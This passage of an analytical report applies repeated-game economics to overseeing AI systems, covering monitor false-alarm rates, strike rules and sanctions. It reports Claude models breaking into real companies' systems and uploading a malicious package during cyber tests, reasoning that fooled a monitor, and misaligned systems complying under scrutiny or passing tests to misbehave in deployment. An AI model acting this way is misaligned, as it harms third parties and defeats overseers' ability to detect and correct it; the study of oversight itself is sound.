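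The proof tracks how much the system's continuation value varies with the signal. This variation is needed to make a deviation unprofitable, and because the system discounts the future, it has to show up in payoffs fairly soon. The square root appears because the overseer cannot make the system's whole future depend on every period's alarm at once. Earlier bounds were based on the incentives after each record separately, so they did not account for this limit and allowed far larger gains for patient players.

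All three quantities are averages over the whole relationship. Suppose a compliant system spends a share V of its discounted time in operation and the rest under restriction or shut down. Deviating whenever it can gains it V × g on average, the detectability of that plan is V times the figure above, and the payoff variance is V × (1 − V). The bound then simplifies to

1 − V ≥ (1 − d) × g² / (d × detectability).

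In the running example, false alarms must therefore waste at least 1.8 percent of the value, compared with 8.3 percent under rules that respond to each alarm as it sounds. At p = 0.10, these minimums rise to 11.8 and 50 percent. The lower minimum also applies when the overseer keeps the alarms secret from the system, and it shrinks towards zero as patience grows, while the higher one stays the same. Judging evidence in batches, as in the review strategies that Wolitzky (2024) discusses in *Topics in Repeated Games*, can therefore reduce the value that false alarms waste.

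It is less clear how close a real overseer can come to the lower figure, because meeting the bound is necessary but not sufficient for a workable rule to exist. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a partial converse, that cooperation is possible once detectability is large enough relative to 1 − d. But their result requires that the players' payoffs can move in separate directions, and an overseer who never allows deviations can only raise or lower both sides' payoffs together.

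The bound is more useful for identifying cases where full compliance is impossible. At d = 0.95 and q = 0.5, it rules out full compliance once p exceeds about 0.29, however the overseer combines the alarms. Checking more often may not help. If the overseer checks twice as often but each check reveals half as much, detectability falls in proportion to 1 − d, so their ratio doesn't change.

### An audit rule that restricts honest agents

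Liu's example for AI agents omits false alarms from the deterrence condition, and its formulas also don't match its audit rule. Each task in a block produces one of two signals. The second appears 50 percent of the time for an honest agent, 60 percent for one kind of deviator and about 27 percent for another. As worded, the rule restricts the agent if any task in the block produces the second signal, but the formulas give the probability that at least one task produces the first.

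For a block of three tasks, the chances of restriction are:

| | Honest agent | First kind of deviator | Second kind of deviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction on the first signal, as in the formulas | 87.5% | 78.4% | 98.1% |
| Restriction on the second signal, as worded | 87.5% | 93.6% | 60.6% |

Correcting the mismatch in either direction does not help, because the rule still restricts one kind of deviator less often than it restricts an honest agent. Longer blocks are worse, because the chance that at least one task produces the triggering signal approaches 100 percent for every agent. With ten tasks per block, the rule restricts 99.9 percent of honest agents.

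The signals are still useful because one kind of deviator produces too many second signals and the other too few. The overseer should count them and act when the count is unusually high or low. Restricting agents with fewer than 40 or more than 60 second signals over 100 tasks would affect 3.5 percent of honest agents, 46 percent of the first kind of deviator and nearly all of the second. None of this affects Liu's main theorems, which compare monitoring systems and do not use the deterrence condition.

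### False alarms in a deployed monitor

The most informative published figures concern Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By default, it used to ask the user before running most commands. In "auto mode", a second model, the classifier, reviews actions that could do real damage and blocks those that go beyond what the user authorized. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports the classifier's error rates as of March 2026.

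The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, checks every action that needs review. The model reasons through the case and makes a final decision only if the filter flags the action.

| | Benign actions blocked (p) | Overeager actions blocked (q) | Likelihood ratio L | Minimum loss for g = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 93.4% | 11 | 20% |
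| Both stages | 0.4% | 83% | about 208 | 1% |

The last two columns are calculated with the running example's formula, counting each checked action as one period. Having the classifier recheck the actions it first flags lowers detection by about ten percentage points and cuts false alarms by a factor of 21. This is an excellent trade for an overseer who wants to attach penalties to the alarm.

The false-alarm rate is more certain than the miss rate. It comes from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, while the 17 percent miss rate comes from only 52 overeager actions, in which the agent was trying to help but overstepped its instructions. The true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. Even at 30 percent, the likelihood ratio would be 175, so the conclusion does not depend much on the smaller sample.

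The product has since changed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment that replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The 1,053 paid testers refused the command 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. In separate tests with synthetic attacks, run with the safety organisation Apollo Research, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened the classifier.

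The 83 and 89 percent detection rates come from different kinds of commands, and clearly dangerous commands are easier to recognize than overeager ones, so the higher rate does not show that detection has improved. The August post did not include a new false-alarm rate. The 0.4 percent rate from March was measured with Sonnet 4.6 on one company's ordinary work, and Anthropic's documentation now lists Claude Sonnet 5 as the default classifier.

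### When nobody has stated the rules

An outside test in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) produced very different numbers. The researchers ran Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. Each task had a fixed list of things the agent was allowed to change, but the requests were deliberately vague about what was on it. The researchers recorded which actions each product's checker blocked, then added a sentence to each request stating the limits and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

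| | Vague request: p | Vague request: q | Vague request: L | Stated limits: p | Stated limits: q | Stated limits: L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 37% | 46% | 1.25 | 2% | 92% | about 46 |
| Codex | 10% | 7% | 0.69 | 3% | 74–80% | about 25 |
| Qwen Code | 31% | 20% | 0.65 | 2% | 80% | about 40 |

When requests were vague, an alarm was almost worthless as evidence. Two of the checkers blocked forbidden actions less often than permitted ones, though in samples this small the differences could be due to chance. Punishing agents for these alarms would deter almost nothing. Even for Claude Code, no penalty could deter a forbidden action that gains the agent more than about a quarter of one period's worth.

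Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned, so a checker could not enforce them. Once the rules were stated, the same products performed about as well as the running example's alarm or better, although a false-alarm rate of 2 percent here means a false alarm on roughly one action in fifty.

Replacing the checker with a stronger model did much less. Yang and colleagues found that it didn't reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. When all three agents repeated the 128 tasks with the limits stated, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. The original violations therefore look like misunderstandings, which a clear instruction would have addressed better than a penalty.

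The added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct, and real users will write worse ones. But the comparison suggests that an overseer troubled by false alarms should check its instructions before it replaces its monitor or redesigns its penalties. It also means that an overseer cannot assume a false-alarm rate measured on one kind of work applies to another. Anthropic's 0.4 percent and the 37 percent in this test were both measured on Claude Code, but with different classifiers and very different tasks.

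### Stopping at the first flag

Suppose Claude Code ended a session the first time the classifier blocked an action. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent and independent errors, a session in which Claude never overstepped would have a 67 percent chance of getting through 100 checked actions, but only a 2 percent chance of getting through 1,000. Anthropic gives this as a reason not to end the session, since even a low error rate per action becomes a serious problem in long tasks.

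When Claude Code's classifier refuses an action, it blocks only that action and tells the agent why, and the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. Anthropic's limits are three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. At either limit, the agent originally stopped and called in the user, or the process ended if no user was available. By August, Claude Code fell back to manual approvals instead.

The chance that a fully compliant session reaches each limit, again with independent errors, is:

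| Checked actions | Any single block | Three blocks in a row | Twenty blocks in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 1 in 160,000 | negligible |
| 1,000 | 98% | 1 in 16,000 | about 1 in 110 million |
| 5,000 | nearly 100% | 1 in 3,100 | 53% |

The limit on consecutive blocks catches frequent overstepping, while the limit on total blocks also catches occasional overstepping. An agent that oversteps with every action would be blocked three times in a row after an average of between four and five actions. One that oversteps in a tenth of its actions would rarely be blocked three times in a row, but it would reach twenty blocks after about 230 actions. The limit on total blocks is a strike rule without expiry, so false alarms alone will trigger it in very long sessions. An overseer who expects sessions of 5,000 checked actions should count only blocks within a recent window.

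Mild penalties are enough for Claude Code partly because its classifier checks actions before they run, so a blocked action gains nothing. In the running example, the alarm sounds after the system has gained from deviating. If the classifier blocks 83 percent of deviations, attempting one that would gain 2 is worth only 0.34 on average, and the penalty needed to deter it shrinks in proportion. A false alarm usually leads to one retry. An overseer that can check actions in advance therefore needs to punish much less, though it still needs some response to a system that keeps trying.

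The fallback to manual approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Users approve 97 percent of ordinary permission requests, and in Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The top step of this ladder therefore replaces the monitor with a less reliable one. However, users may pay more attention when an agent has just been blocked three times. They reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they look closely at some decisions.

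How much time an interruption wastes also depends on whether anyone is there to deal with it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for long-running models that can pause a session and alert the user, who may resume the work after a false alarm. This temporary restriction lasts until someone checks the alert, which might take a minute if the user is at their desk. But in an interview for Vorwerck's *Running auto mode in production* (2026), an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro described starting an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. A false alarm at 11 p.m. would have stopped that agent for most of the night.

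Vorwerck also reports that about 10 percent of sessions at the software company Gusto since mid-May included at least one block. A rule of stopping at the first flag would therefore have ended about one session in ten. Vorwerck presents the figure as evidence that the classifier is useful, but false alarms alone could produce it. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, a session with 26 checked actions has a 10 percent chance of a block even if the agent does nothing wrong.

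### Errors that come together

The calculations above assume that false alarms are independent of each other. In practice, whatever caused the first one is often still there when the agent tries again.

Suppose the overall rate stays at 0.4 percent, but half of all false blocks are followed immediately by another. A compliant session of 1,000 checked actions then has about a 39 percent chance of three false blocks in a row, compared with 1 in 16,000 if errors are independent. If the rule is to stop at the first flag, about 13 percent of compliant sessions survive instead of 2 percent, because the same number of false alarms falls into fewer clusters. A limit on consecutive alarms is therefore very sensitive to correlation between errors, and an overseer should test it on real sequences of actions before relying on it.

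Some evidence suggests that false alarms cluster. After Yang and colleagues stated the limits of each task, eight false blocks remained for Claude Code. Four involved one way of cancelling jobs, and three involved deleting remote branches. An agent whose legitimate work is cancelling jobs could therefore set off repeated false alarms.

A fault in the checker can have an even wider effect. In the same study, Claude Opus 5.5 served as a replacement checker and refused all 197 requests that reached the second stage. Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block, so false blocks on a set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134, although the agent's actions were the same. According to Anthropic's documentation, a similar problem can occur in ordinary use when a network gateway cuts responses short, causing Claude Code to deny actions it could not review. Blocking is a sensible precaution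 in such cases, but these blocks provide no information about the agent and should not count towards a penalty.

Correlation between alarms also weakens the case for waiting until they accumulate. In the running example, two independent alarms are 625 times as likely after two deviations as after two periods of compliance. If the second alarm repeats the first one's mistake, the ratio stays at 25. An overseer should therefore count separate causes and treat five blocks on the same harmless command as one piece of evidence.

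Comparing sessions can help to identify a shared cause. If alarms start across many unrelated tasks at once, a change in the monitor is an obvious possible cause. The overseer can check by replaying earlier actions known to be harmless to see whether the monitor now blocks them. If it doesn't, the overseer has to consider the agents as well, since copies of one model can start to misbehave together.

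## Does an alarm reveal a choice or a fixed character?

In the running example, every alarm is false, so the overseer learns nothing about the system from an alarm. This is because the example assumes that the overseer already knows how the system weighs gains against losses. Most overseers are less sure of what they have deployed. The system might follow its instructions even if nobody were watching, or it might break them whatever the penalty.

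A sanction can deter a system that weighs consequences, or it can remove one whose behaviour no penalty would change. Models of pure deterrence cover only the first of these uses.

An aligned system needs no deterrence, so the rule affects it only through false alarms. Under the six-period restriction, it loses 9.1 percent of its value to prevent deviations it would never have committed. Whether the restriction is worthwhile depends on how many systems would deviate without a penalty. If one in ten would do so in every period, the restriction is worthwhile when a period of deviation sets the overseer back by more than 0.91 periods of normal operation. If one in 100 would, the setback must exceed 9.1 periods.

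An overseer may also restrict a system whose character it has known from the start. In *Repeated delegation*, Lipnowski and Ramos (2020) study a principal who decides each period whether to let an agent judge a project or to freeze adoption, which gives both nothing. As Hajiaghayi, Mahdavi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Regret Analysis of Repeated Delegated Choice*, the agent wants to adopt every project, good or bad, because the principal bears the cost. The principal rewards restraint now by allowing some bad projects later, but cannot credibly promise to keep doing so forever. Lipnowski and Ramos find that in the best equilibria, the agent inevitably loses autonomy over time.

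The principal in this model never learns anything bad about the agent, so tighter restrictions late in a relationship don't necessarily mean that trust was misplaced. But the arrangement works only if the principal can tolerate some bad projects, and in the running example it can't.

### How much an alarm proves

Now suppose that one system in 1,000 is bad, meaning that it deviates in every period, and that the rest always comply. Take a detection rate of 0.83 and a false-alarm rate of 0.004, the rates Anthropic reported for Claude Code's classifier. Among a million systems, each checked once, the alarms divide as follows:

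| | Bad systems | Compliant systems | Chance that a system with this record is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Alarm at the first check | 830 | 3,996 | 17% |
| Alarms at the first two checks, independent errors | 689 | 16 | 98% |

Even with this good monitor, a single alarm is probably false, because compliant systems are much more common than noncompliant ones. After a second alarm, the system is almost certainly noncompliant.

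The probability that a system is bad after an alarm depends heavily on how common bad systems are, which is usually a guess. A single alarm raises the probability to 68 percent if one system in 100 is bad, but to only 2 percent if one in 10,000 is.

The result also depends on errors being independent. If half of all false alarms repeat at the next check because the same harmless command triggers them, about 2,000 compliant systems set off two alarms instead of 16. The probability that a system with two alarms is noncompliant then falls from 98 percent to 26 percent.

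A bad system that rarely deviates is even harder to identify. If it deviates in one period out of 100, it sets off an alarm in about 1.2 percent of periods, compared with 0.4 percent for a compliant system. After two alarms, the probability that the system is bad is still below 1 percent. The overseer needs roughly 1,250 checks and about 15 alarms before that probability reaches 50 percent. By then, a bad system will have deviated about a dozen times.

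An overseer can gather evidence faster by using copies of one AI model. If the copies share the same disposition, the overseer can pool their records and collect 1,250 checks in an afternoon. The conclusion then applies to all of them, so replacing one copy with another achieves nothing. Pooling does not remove errors that affect every copy's record, such as a fault in the monitor.

### When to stop

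The overseer should shut the system down when the expected harm of continuing exceeds the value it would lose. Let b be the probability that the system is bad and H the net harm of one period of deviation, measured in periods of normal operation. Suppose the overseer would let the system run until the next alarm and then shut it down. Write n for the discounted number of times a bad system would deviate before that happens, and W for the discounted number of periods a compliant one would work. Immediate shutdown is better if

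b × n × H > (1 − b) × W.

With d = 0.95 and the error rates above, n = 1/(1 − 0.95 × 0.17), or about 1.19, and W = 1/(1 − 0.95 × 0.996), or about 18.6. The harm that justifies shutdown falls steeply as alarms accumulate:

| Record | Probability that the system is bad | Shut down if one deviation does more harm than |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 0.1% | about 15,600 periods' worth |
| One alarm | 17% | about 75 periods' worth |
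| Two independent alarms | 98% | about 0.4 periods' worth |

For any harm between 0.4 and 75 periods' worth, the overseer should keep the system after one alarm and shut it down after two. Graduated sanctions therefore make sense even if penalties never deter any system, because the overseer has learned more by the second alarm.

If the monitor blocks the actions it flags, only the deviations it misses do harm, and the threshold after one alarm rises from 75 to about 440 periods' worth. But irreversible harm is a reason to stop earlier.

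Economists have studied similar rules for employees and contractors. In *Delegation and Learning* (Datta, 2020), a principal learns an agent's ability from project results. A project can fail because the agent is incapable or because the project was poor, and only the agent knows the project's quality. Under the best contract, the principal tolerates a finite number of failures.

### Restriction as time to investigate

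In Green and Porter's cartel model, the firms learn nothing during a price war, which deters cheating only because they lose money. If the overseer is unsure of an AI system's character, a restriction also prevents harm while people find out what happened.

Suppose an investigation takes five periods, during which the system does not run. It clears 95 percent of compliant systems and wrongly clears 5 percent of bad ones. After one alarm, when the probability that the system is bad is 17 percent, investigating is better than letting it run if a deviation would do more harm than about 21 periods of operation are worth. Investigating is also better than immediate shutdown until that harm reaches about 1,400 periods' worth. Without the option to investigate, the overseer would have to choose between keeping a system that might do serious harm and permanently shutting down one that is probably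 compliant.

The range shrinks quickly as investigators clear more bad systems. If they clear half of them, it runs only from about 32 to 140 periods' worth.

The overseer of an AI model can restart it from the moment before the suspicious action, change one piece of evidence and compare the results. A court cannot put Rubinstein's driver back on the road a hundred times to see how often he checks his headlight.

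The prospect of an investigation may also reveal information. *Resource Allocation with Midterm Review* (2026) studies an agent who privately knows the fixed quality of a project and always wants more resources for it. The principal can use the coming review to get the agent to reveal that quality at the start.

### Good behaviour on probation

These calculations all assume that a bad system keeps deviating. But a patient bad system may comply while it knows the overseer is watching closely, in which case a clean record is weaker evidence of a good system than it seems.

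Suppose half of the bad systems deviate at every check, and the other half stop after their first alarm. After one alarm, the overseer puts the system on probation and sees no further alarms for 20 periods. This record almost rules out a system that deviates at every check, but a bad system that stopped after its first alarm would have produced the same record as a compliant one. The probability that the system is bad therefore falls only from 17 to 9 percent, and a longer probation would not lower it further.

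Probation is still useful to the overseer, since a system that complies does no harm in the meantime. It becomes dangerous if the overseer takes the clean record as proof of good character and relaxes oversight or grants new permissions. Effective deterrence makes this mistake more likely, because it makes bad systems look like good ones.

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies a severe version of the problem, in which an overseer tests a system before deciding whether to deploy it, but cannot punish it. A misaligned system wants to take a harmful action in deployment, and would rather not be deployed than do the job properly. If it can distinguish tests from deployment, it passes every test and then misbehaves, so the tests are useless.

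The proposed remedy is to make tests and deployment look identical and to erase the system's memory between them. The system must then behave well with the same probability every time. If it always behaves well, it never gets what it wants, and if it never does, the overseer never deploys it. Suppose the overseer requires a clean result in all N tests. Let R be the system's gain from the harmful action in deployment, relative to its loss from having to do the job properly. Its best probability of behaving well is

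[N/(N + 1)] × [R/(R + 1)].

For R = 1, a misaligned system passes a single test 25 percent of the time, three tests about 5 percent of the time, and ten tests about once in 2,700 attempts. Chen and colleagues call this screening.

If the system wants deployment badly enough, the overseer can do better by disciplining it than by screening it. Let G be the overseer's benefit from good behaviour divided by the harm from bad behaviour. A misaligned system will accept deployment if it has to behave well no more than R/(R + 1) of the time, and the overseer gains from deploying it if it behaves well at least 1/(G + 1) of the time. With R = 4 and G = 1, these figures are 80 and 50 percent, so both sides could gain from a deployment in which the system behaves well 70 percent of the time. Such an arrangement is possible when R is greater than 1/G. Otherwise, screening is the best the overseer can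 do.

Disciplining a system requires an overseer that has committed in advance to how it will respond to test results. Without that commitment, an overseer that gained from deploying a system it knew was misaligned would deploy it whatever the test result, and the system would have no reason to behave. Screening with erased memory does not need this commitment.

An overseer running a probation usually has neither advantage, because the system remembers its record and the overseer can change its mind. For that case, Chen and colleagues prove that tests do not help, even if the overseer randomizes how many it runs. By the last possible round, a misaligned system knows that it is in deployment and misbehaves. The overseer foresees this, and a clean record does not change the probability of misalignment, so it deploys only if it was already confident enough before testing.

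The remedy depends on two assumptions. The first is that the overseer judges every test correctly, so one bad result proves misalignment. With the running example's false-alarm rate of 2 percent, requiring ten clean tests would reject 18 percent of aligned systems, and requiring more would reject a larger share. An overseer with a noisy monitor would have to allow some failures. The second assumption is that the system never sees a clue that appears only in deployment. Screening still works if clues suggest deployment without proving it, as long as each clue sometimes appears in tests too.

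Erasing memory also conflicts with graduated sanctions, which deter only a system that knows its record. The overseer may have to choose between deterring the system and learning its character.

### Claude's break-ins during cybersecurity tests

Anthropic faced these questions in the summer of 2026, when it discovered that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. In the tests, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional network. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open.

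Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) reported real-world incidents in six of 141,006 runs. Four involved attacks on the same company. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", largely because the models had reasoned that they were in a simulation.

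In September, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation. It instead attributed the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that its surroundings are real, and to recklessness in pursuing a task. It also said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' accounts of what they believed.

The new assessment drew on experiments that restarted the models partway through the incidents with altered evidence:

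- **Claude Mythos 5** acknowledged possible harm more often when the signs of a real environment were clearer, but it went on attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** had recognized that its target was a real company and assumed that the attack was allowed. With added clues that nobody had authorized it, the model attacked significantly less often.
- **An internal research model** had stopped by itself once it realized that the target was real, which the July post treated as an encouraging sign. In most of the reruns, it continued the attack.

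The original transcripts alone could not have established these differences. The differences suggest that clearer instructions would improve Opus 4.7's behaviour much more than Mythos 5's. They also show that one instance of good behaviour proves little. None of the experiments varied the penalty for misbehaving, so they do not establish whether a threat would have deterred any of the models.

The six runs were weaker evidence than six independent alarms because they all depended on the same false statement about internet access. In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model still took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. The configuration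 mistake therefore cannot fully explain the model's behavior, although in both sets of tests the model was asked to carry out an attack and the usual safeguards were absent.

For the September assessment, Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. At these rates, one harmful run is weak evidence of which kind of model produced it. Ten runs would usually be enough to tell, because a model like Mythos 5 would take a severely harmful action in at least six of them 98 percent of the time, and a model like the newer ones would do so about 6 percent of the time.

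It is less clear what the simulation reveals about real settings. In every harmful run, the model had correctly concluded that some part of the situation was fake. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment. In AISI's own simulations, Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

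Biased reasoning can also mislead the monitor. An offline monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning flagged only about 1 percent of its actions during the PyPI incident, because the model's talk of a simulation misled the monitor too. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. Claude Code's classifier would have blocked 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions but only 7 percent of the internal research model's. Not every action was a violation, so these percentages are not true detection rates. But if the detection rate were 7 percent, two independent alarms would raise a probability of one in 1,000 to only 23 percent.

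### The restrictions that followed

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23, the day it began reviewing the transcripts. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that evaluations had resumed by the end of August with a new monitor, which blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers had to agree to isolate their test systems, check that each task was solvable and state its limits as instructions. Some training environments stayed closed until someone could review them.

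These restrictions were temporary, came with an investigation, and applied to the places where the models ran. Anthropic did not remove Mythos 5, and in late August some partners still had access to it without cybersecurity safeguards. The restrictions were a reasonable first response to a failure of containment, but they did not change the model's disposition.

According to the same post, human reviewers dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which kept those environments in use too long. An overseer who has seen many false alarms may come to expect them and then clear bad systems too easily when investigating.

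Developers can also change a model's disposition, an option the stopping rule leaves out. Anthropic trained a version of Mythos 5 with exercises that reward a model for accepting that it cannot finish a task. The company released a version without them, partly because employees found that version more usable, and now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, a version with more such exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

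But retraining produces a new system, which the overseer then has to judge with little or no record of its behavior. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware they were being tested. If awareness explains much of the improvement, the newer models' test results are weak evidence of how they would behave in deployment.

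## Will the punishment be carried out?

All four rules assume that the overseer imposes the penalty whenever an alarm calls for it. But when a rule deters completely, the overseer knows that every alarm is false. It then has a reason to skip a penalty such as a six-period restriction, which would sacrifice useful work and correct nothing. Yet if it doesn't punish, deterrence collapses.

The standard answer is that the overseer punishes to protect the future value of the deployment. If it lets an alarm pass, the system may stop expecting alarms to have consequences and deviate from then on. The deployment would then be worth nothing to the overseer, a worse outcome than six periods without service.

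To work out how likely that collapse must be before the overseer prefers to punish, suppose the overseer pardons the system once. If the arrangement collapses, the overseer gets 0 from then on. Otherwise, the system keeps complying and the rule applies as before.

| Penalty due | Value if the overseer imposes it | Value if it pardons and the system still complies | Chance of collapse that justifies the penalty |
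|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent shutdown after any alarm | 0 | 0.725 | 100% |
| Six-period restriction | 0.668 | 0.909 | 26% |
| Shutdown after a losing draw in the lottery | 0 | 0.917 | 100% |
| Two strikes: one-period restriction at the first alarm | 0.688 | 0.725 | 5% |
| Two strikes: shutdown at the second alarm | 0 | 0.725 | 100% |

An overseer will rarely be certain that one pardon would cause a collapse, so it will probably not shut down a system it believes to be innocent. If a collapse also does harm, the overseer would punish at a lower probability of collapse. When that harm equals the value of ten periods of operation, the threshold is 59 percent for shutdown and 17 percent for the six-period restriction.

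The first step of the two-strike ladder, a one-period restriction, is the most credible penalty in the table, but most of its deterrent effect comes from the threat of shutdown at the next step. If the system believes the overseer will never go beyond the restriction, the first step is far too mild to deter it.

### Agreeing to forget the alarm

The standard answer also has a gap, because it relies on the system deviating after a pardon, even though both sides would do better if they forgot the alarm and carried on as before. Economists call this renegotiation, and a rule is renegotiation-proof if the two sides would never both want to abandon it. *Strategy revision opportunities and collusion* explains that firms in a cartel may be unable to commit credibly to the punishments that collusion requires if they can revise their strategies. An overseer and an AI system can renegotiate without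 bargaining if the overseer announces that this alarm doesn't count and the system believes that the next one will.

Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin proposed a strict test in 1989. A rule fails if, at some point, both sides would rather switch to another point in the same rule. In the running example, the system and the overseer always receive the same amount, so any penalty is worse for both than normal operation. All four rules therefore fail the test, as does every other rule that deters.

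The test rules out much less in games between competing firms, where a punishment can benefit some firms, which will then refuse to call it off. An overseer could create a similar conflict of interest by moving a restricted system's work to another system. The overseer would then lose little by keeping the restriction in place, so it would have little reason to forgive.

David Pearce suggested a less strict test in 1987. Two parties who abandon a punishment need a new agreement, and that agreement will need punishments too. They have little reason to reject a penalty as too harsh if the new agreement will eventually require one just as harsh. A rule therefore passes if no other workable rule has a milder worst point.

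In the running example, every rule that deters must lower the system's value by at least 0.219 from a best value of at most 0.917, so the value at the rule's worst point cannot be above about 0.697. A temporary restriction that is just long enough to deter reaches that level. Permanent shutdown, the lottery and the two-strike ladder all have a worst point of 0, where both sides would prefer to switch to a temporary restriction.

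Graduated sanctions have a partial defence. Their later steps are harsher in case the overseer has misjudged the deviation gain or the system's character. If a second alarm makes such a misjudgment more likely, the overseer has a reason, which Pearce's test does not include, to impose the harsher penalty.

### A government that cannot bind itself

*The Political Economy of Indirect Control* (Padró i Miquel and Yared, 2012) models punishment when the punisher cannot commit to it in advance. In the model, a government relies on a local authority to prevent disturbances such as riots. The government sees how large each disturbance is but not how hard the authority tried to prevent it. It can leave the authority in charge or intervene, and it can use more force than the immediate problem requires. For example, a curfew in the neighbourhoods prone to riots might be enough to contain them. Extending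 it to the whole region would prevent few further riots, but would hurt the authority and cost the government more.

If the government could commit, it would intervene rarely and then stay forever, using excessive force throughout. The threat would be so severe that the government could overlook more disturbances before intervening. Without commitment, this plan fails because the government would stop using the extra force once it had intervened.

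Interventions are temporary and recur. The authority makes an effort because a large disturbance could trigger an intervention. The government carries out an intervention, even though it loses by doing so, because otherwise the authority would stop trying and the government would have to do the job itself indefinitely. Cooperation afterwards makes up for what the government loses by punishing.

This limits how severe an intervention can be. The more force the government uses, the sooner cooperation has to resume to make it worthwhile. Extra force at first makes the punishment worse for the authority, but beyond a certain point the shorter duration outweighs it. At the best intensity, force and time are equally efficient ways to punish:

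The cost to the government of more force, divided by the resulting loss to the authority, equals the cost to the government of more time, divided by the loss to the authority that results from that time.

The overseer in the running example gets 0 during a restriction, which is no worse than giving up the system altogether. It can therefore credibly threaten a restriction of any length, if we set renegotiation aside. But a real overseer may also have to pay for idle hardware, compensate customers or hire people to do the work. Let c be this extra cost per restricted period, measured in periods of normal operation, and suppose the overseer could avoid it by abandoning the system for good. A restriction of T periods is then credible only if

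c × (1 − dᵀ) ≤ dᵀ × (the overseer's value in normal operation).

Once we count the cost of future restrictions in that value, the limits are:

| Extra cost per restricted period, c | Longest credible restriction |
|---|---|
| 0 | any length |
| 0.5 | 17 periods |
| 1 | 10 periods |
| 2 | 6 periods |
| 3 | 4 periods |

Deterring a gain of 2 takes a six-period suspension, so an overseer whose extra cost is much above 2 cannot credibly deter it with a full suspension. Such an overseer needs a penalty that harms the system as much but harms the overseer less, such as withdrawing a few permissions for longer. In this calculation, losing a valuable service does not by itself make the threat less credible, because the overseer's reward for waiting is getting the service back.

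Padró i Miquel and Yared also find that interventions are more intense, more frequent and shorter when the authority faces a larger temptation. In their model, the loss from interventions during cooperation shrinks towards zero as both sides become very patient, because the largest disturbances are almost conclusive evidence of neglect and a patient government can wait for one. In the running example, the loss stays at 8.3 percent because the alarm's likelihood ratio is never above 25.

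The result changes if the government can replace the authority. Below a certain cost of replacement, it always replaces the authority and never intervenes. Similarly, an overseer with a spare system ready can shut one down with little hesitation, which makes the threat of permanent shutdown far more credible. But the threat deters only a system that values its own operation more than an identical successor's, because a system that cares equally about both would lose nothing by being replaced.

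### Partners who could have settled for less

Experiments can test theories of renegotiation, which are about what people would agree to. Embrey, Fréchette and Stacchetti (2016), in *An Experimental Study of Imperfect Public Monitoring*, had pairs of participants work repeatedly on a joint project. Each partner chose how much costly effort to make, and the other could not see the choice. Both then learned whether the project had succeeded, which was more likely the harder they had worked. Partners could also make non-binding agreements, including plans for what to do after a success or a failure, so they could agree on a punishment in advance and later decide whether to carry it out.

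In one version of the game, 77 people chose between two levels of effort under two sets of payoffs. Another version added a medium level. By Pearce's test, partners should then have been able to sustain only medium effort instead of high, because the punishments needed to support high effort would no longer survive renegotiation. But participants rarely chose medium effort.

The theory predicted the length of punishments more accurately. When it predicted short punishments, forgiving strategies were more common among participants who cooperated. In the two-level games, an estimated 6 percent of participants used a grim trigger. Another 33 percent used more complex strategies that began with cooperation and either tolerated some failures or returned to cooperation after a punishment.

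These partners had a reason to punish that the overseer in the model lacks. An estimated 18 percent of participants never cooperated, so a failed project was evidence of shirking. Most overseers also cannot be sure what they have deployed, and a cautious one would pause the system after an alarm for that reason alone.

### When the system can resist

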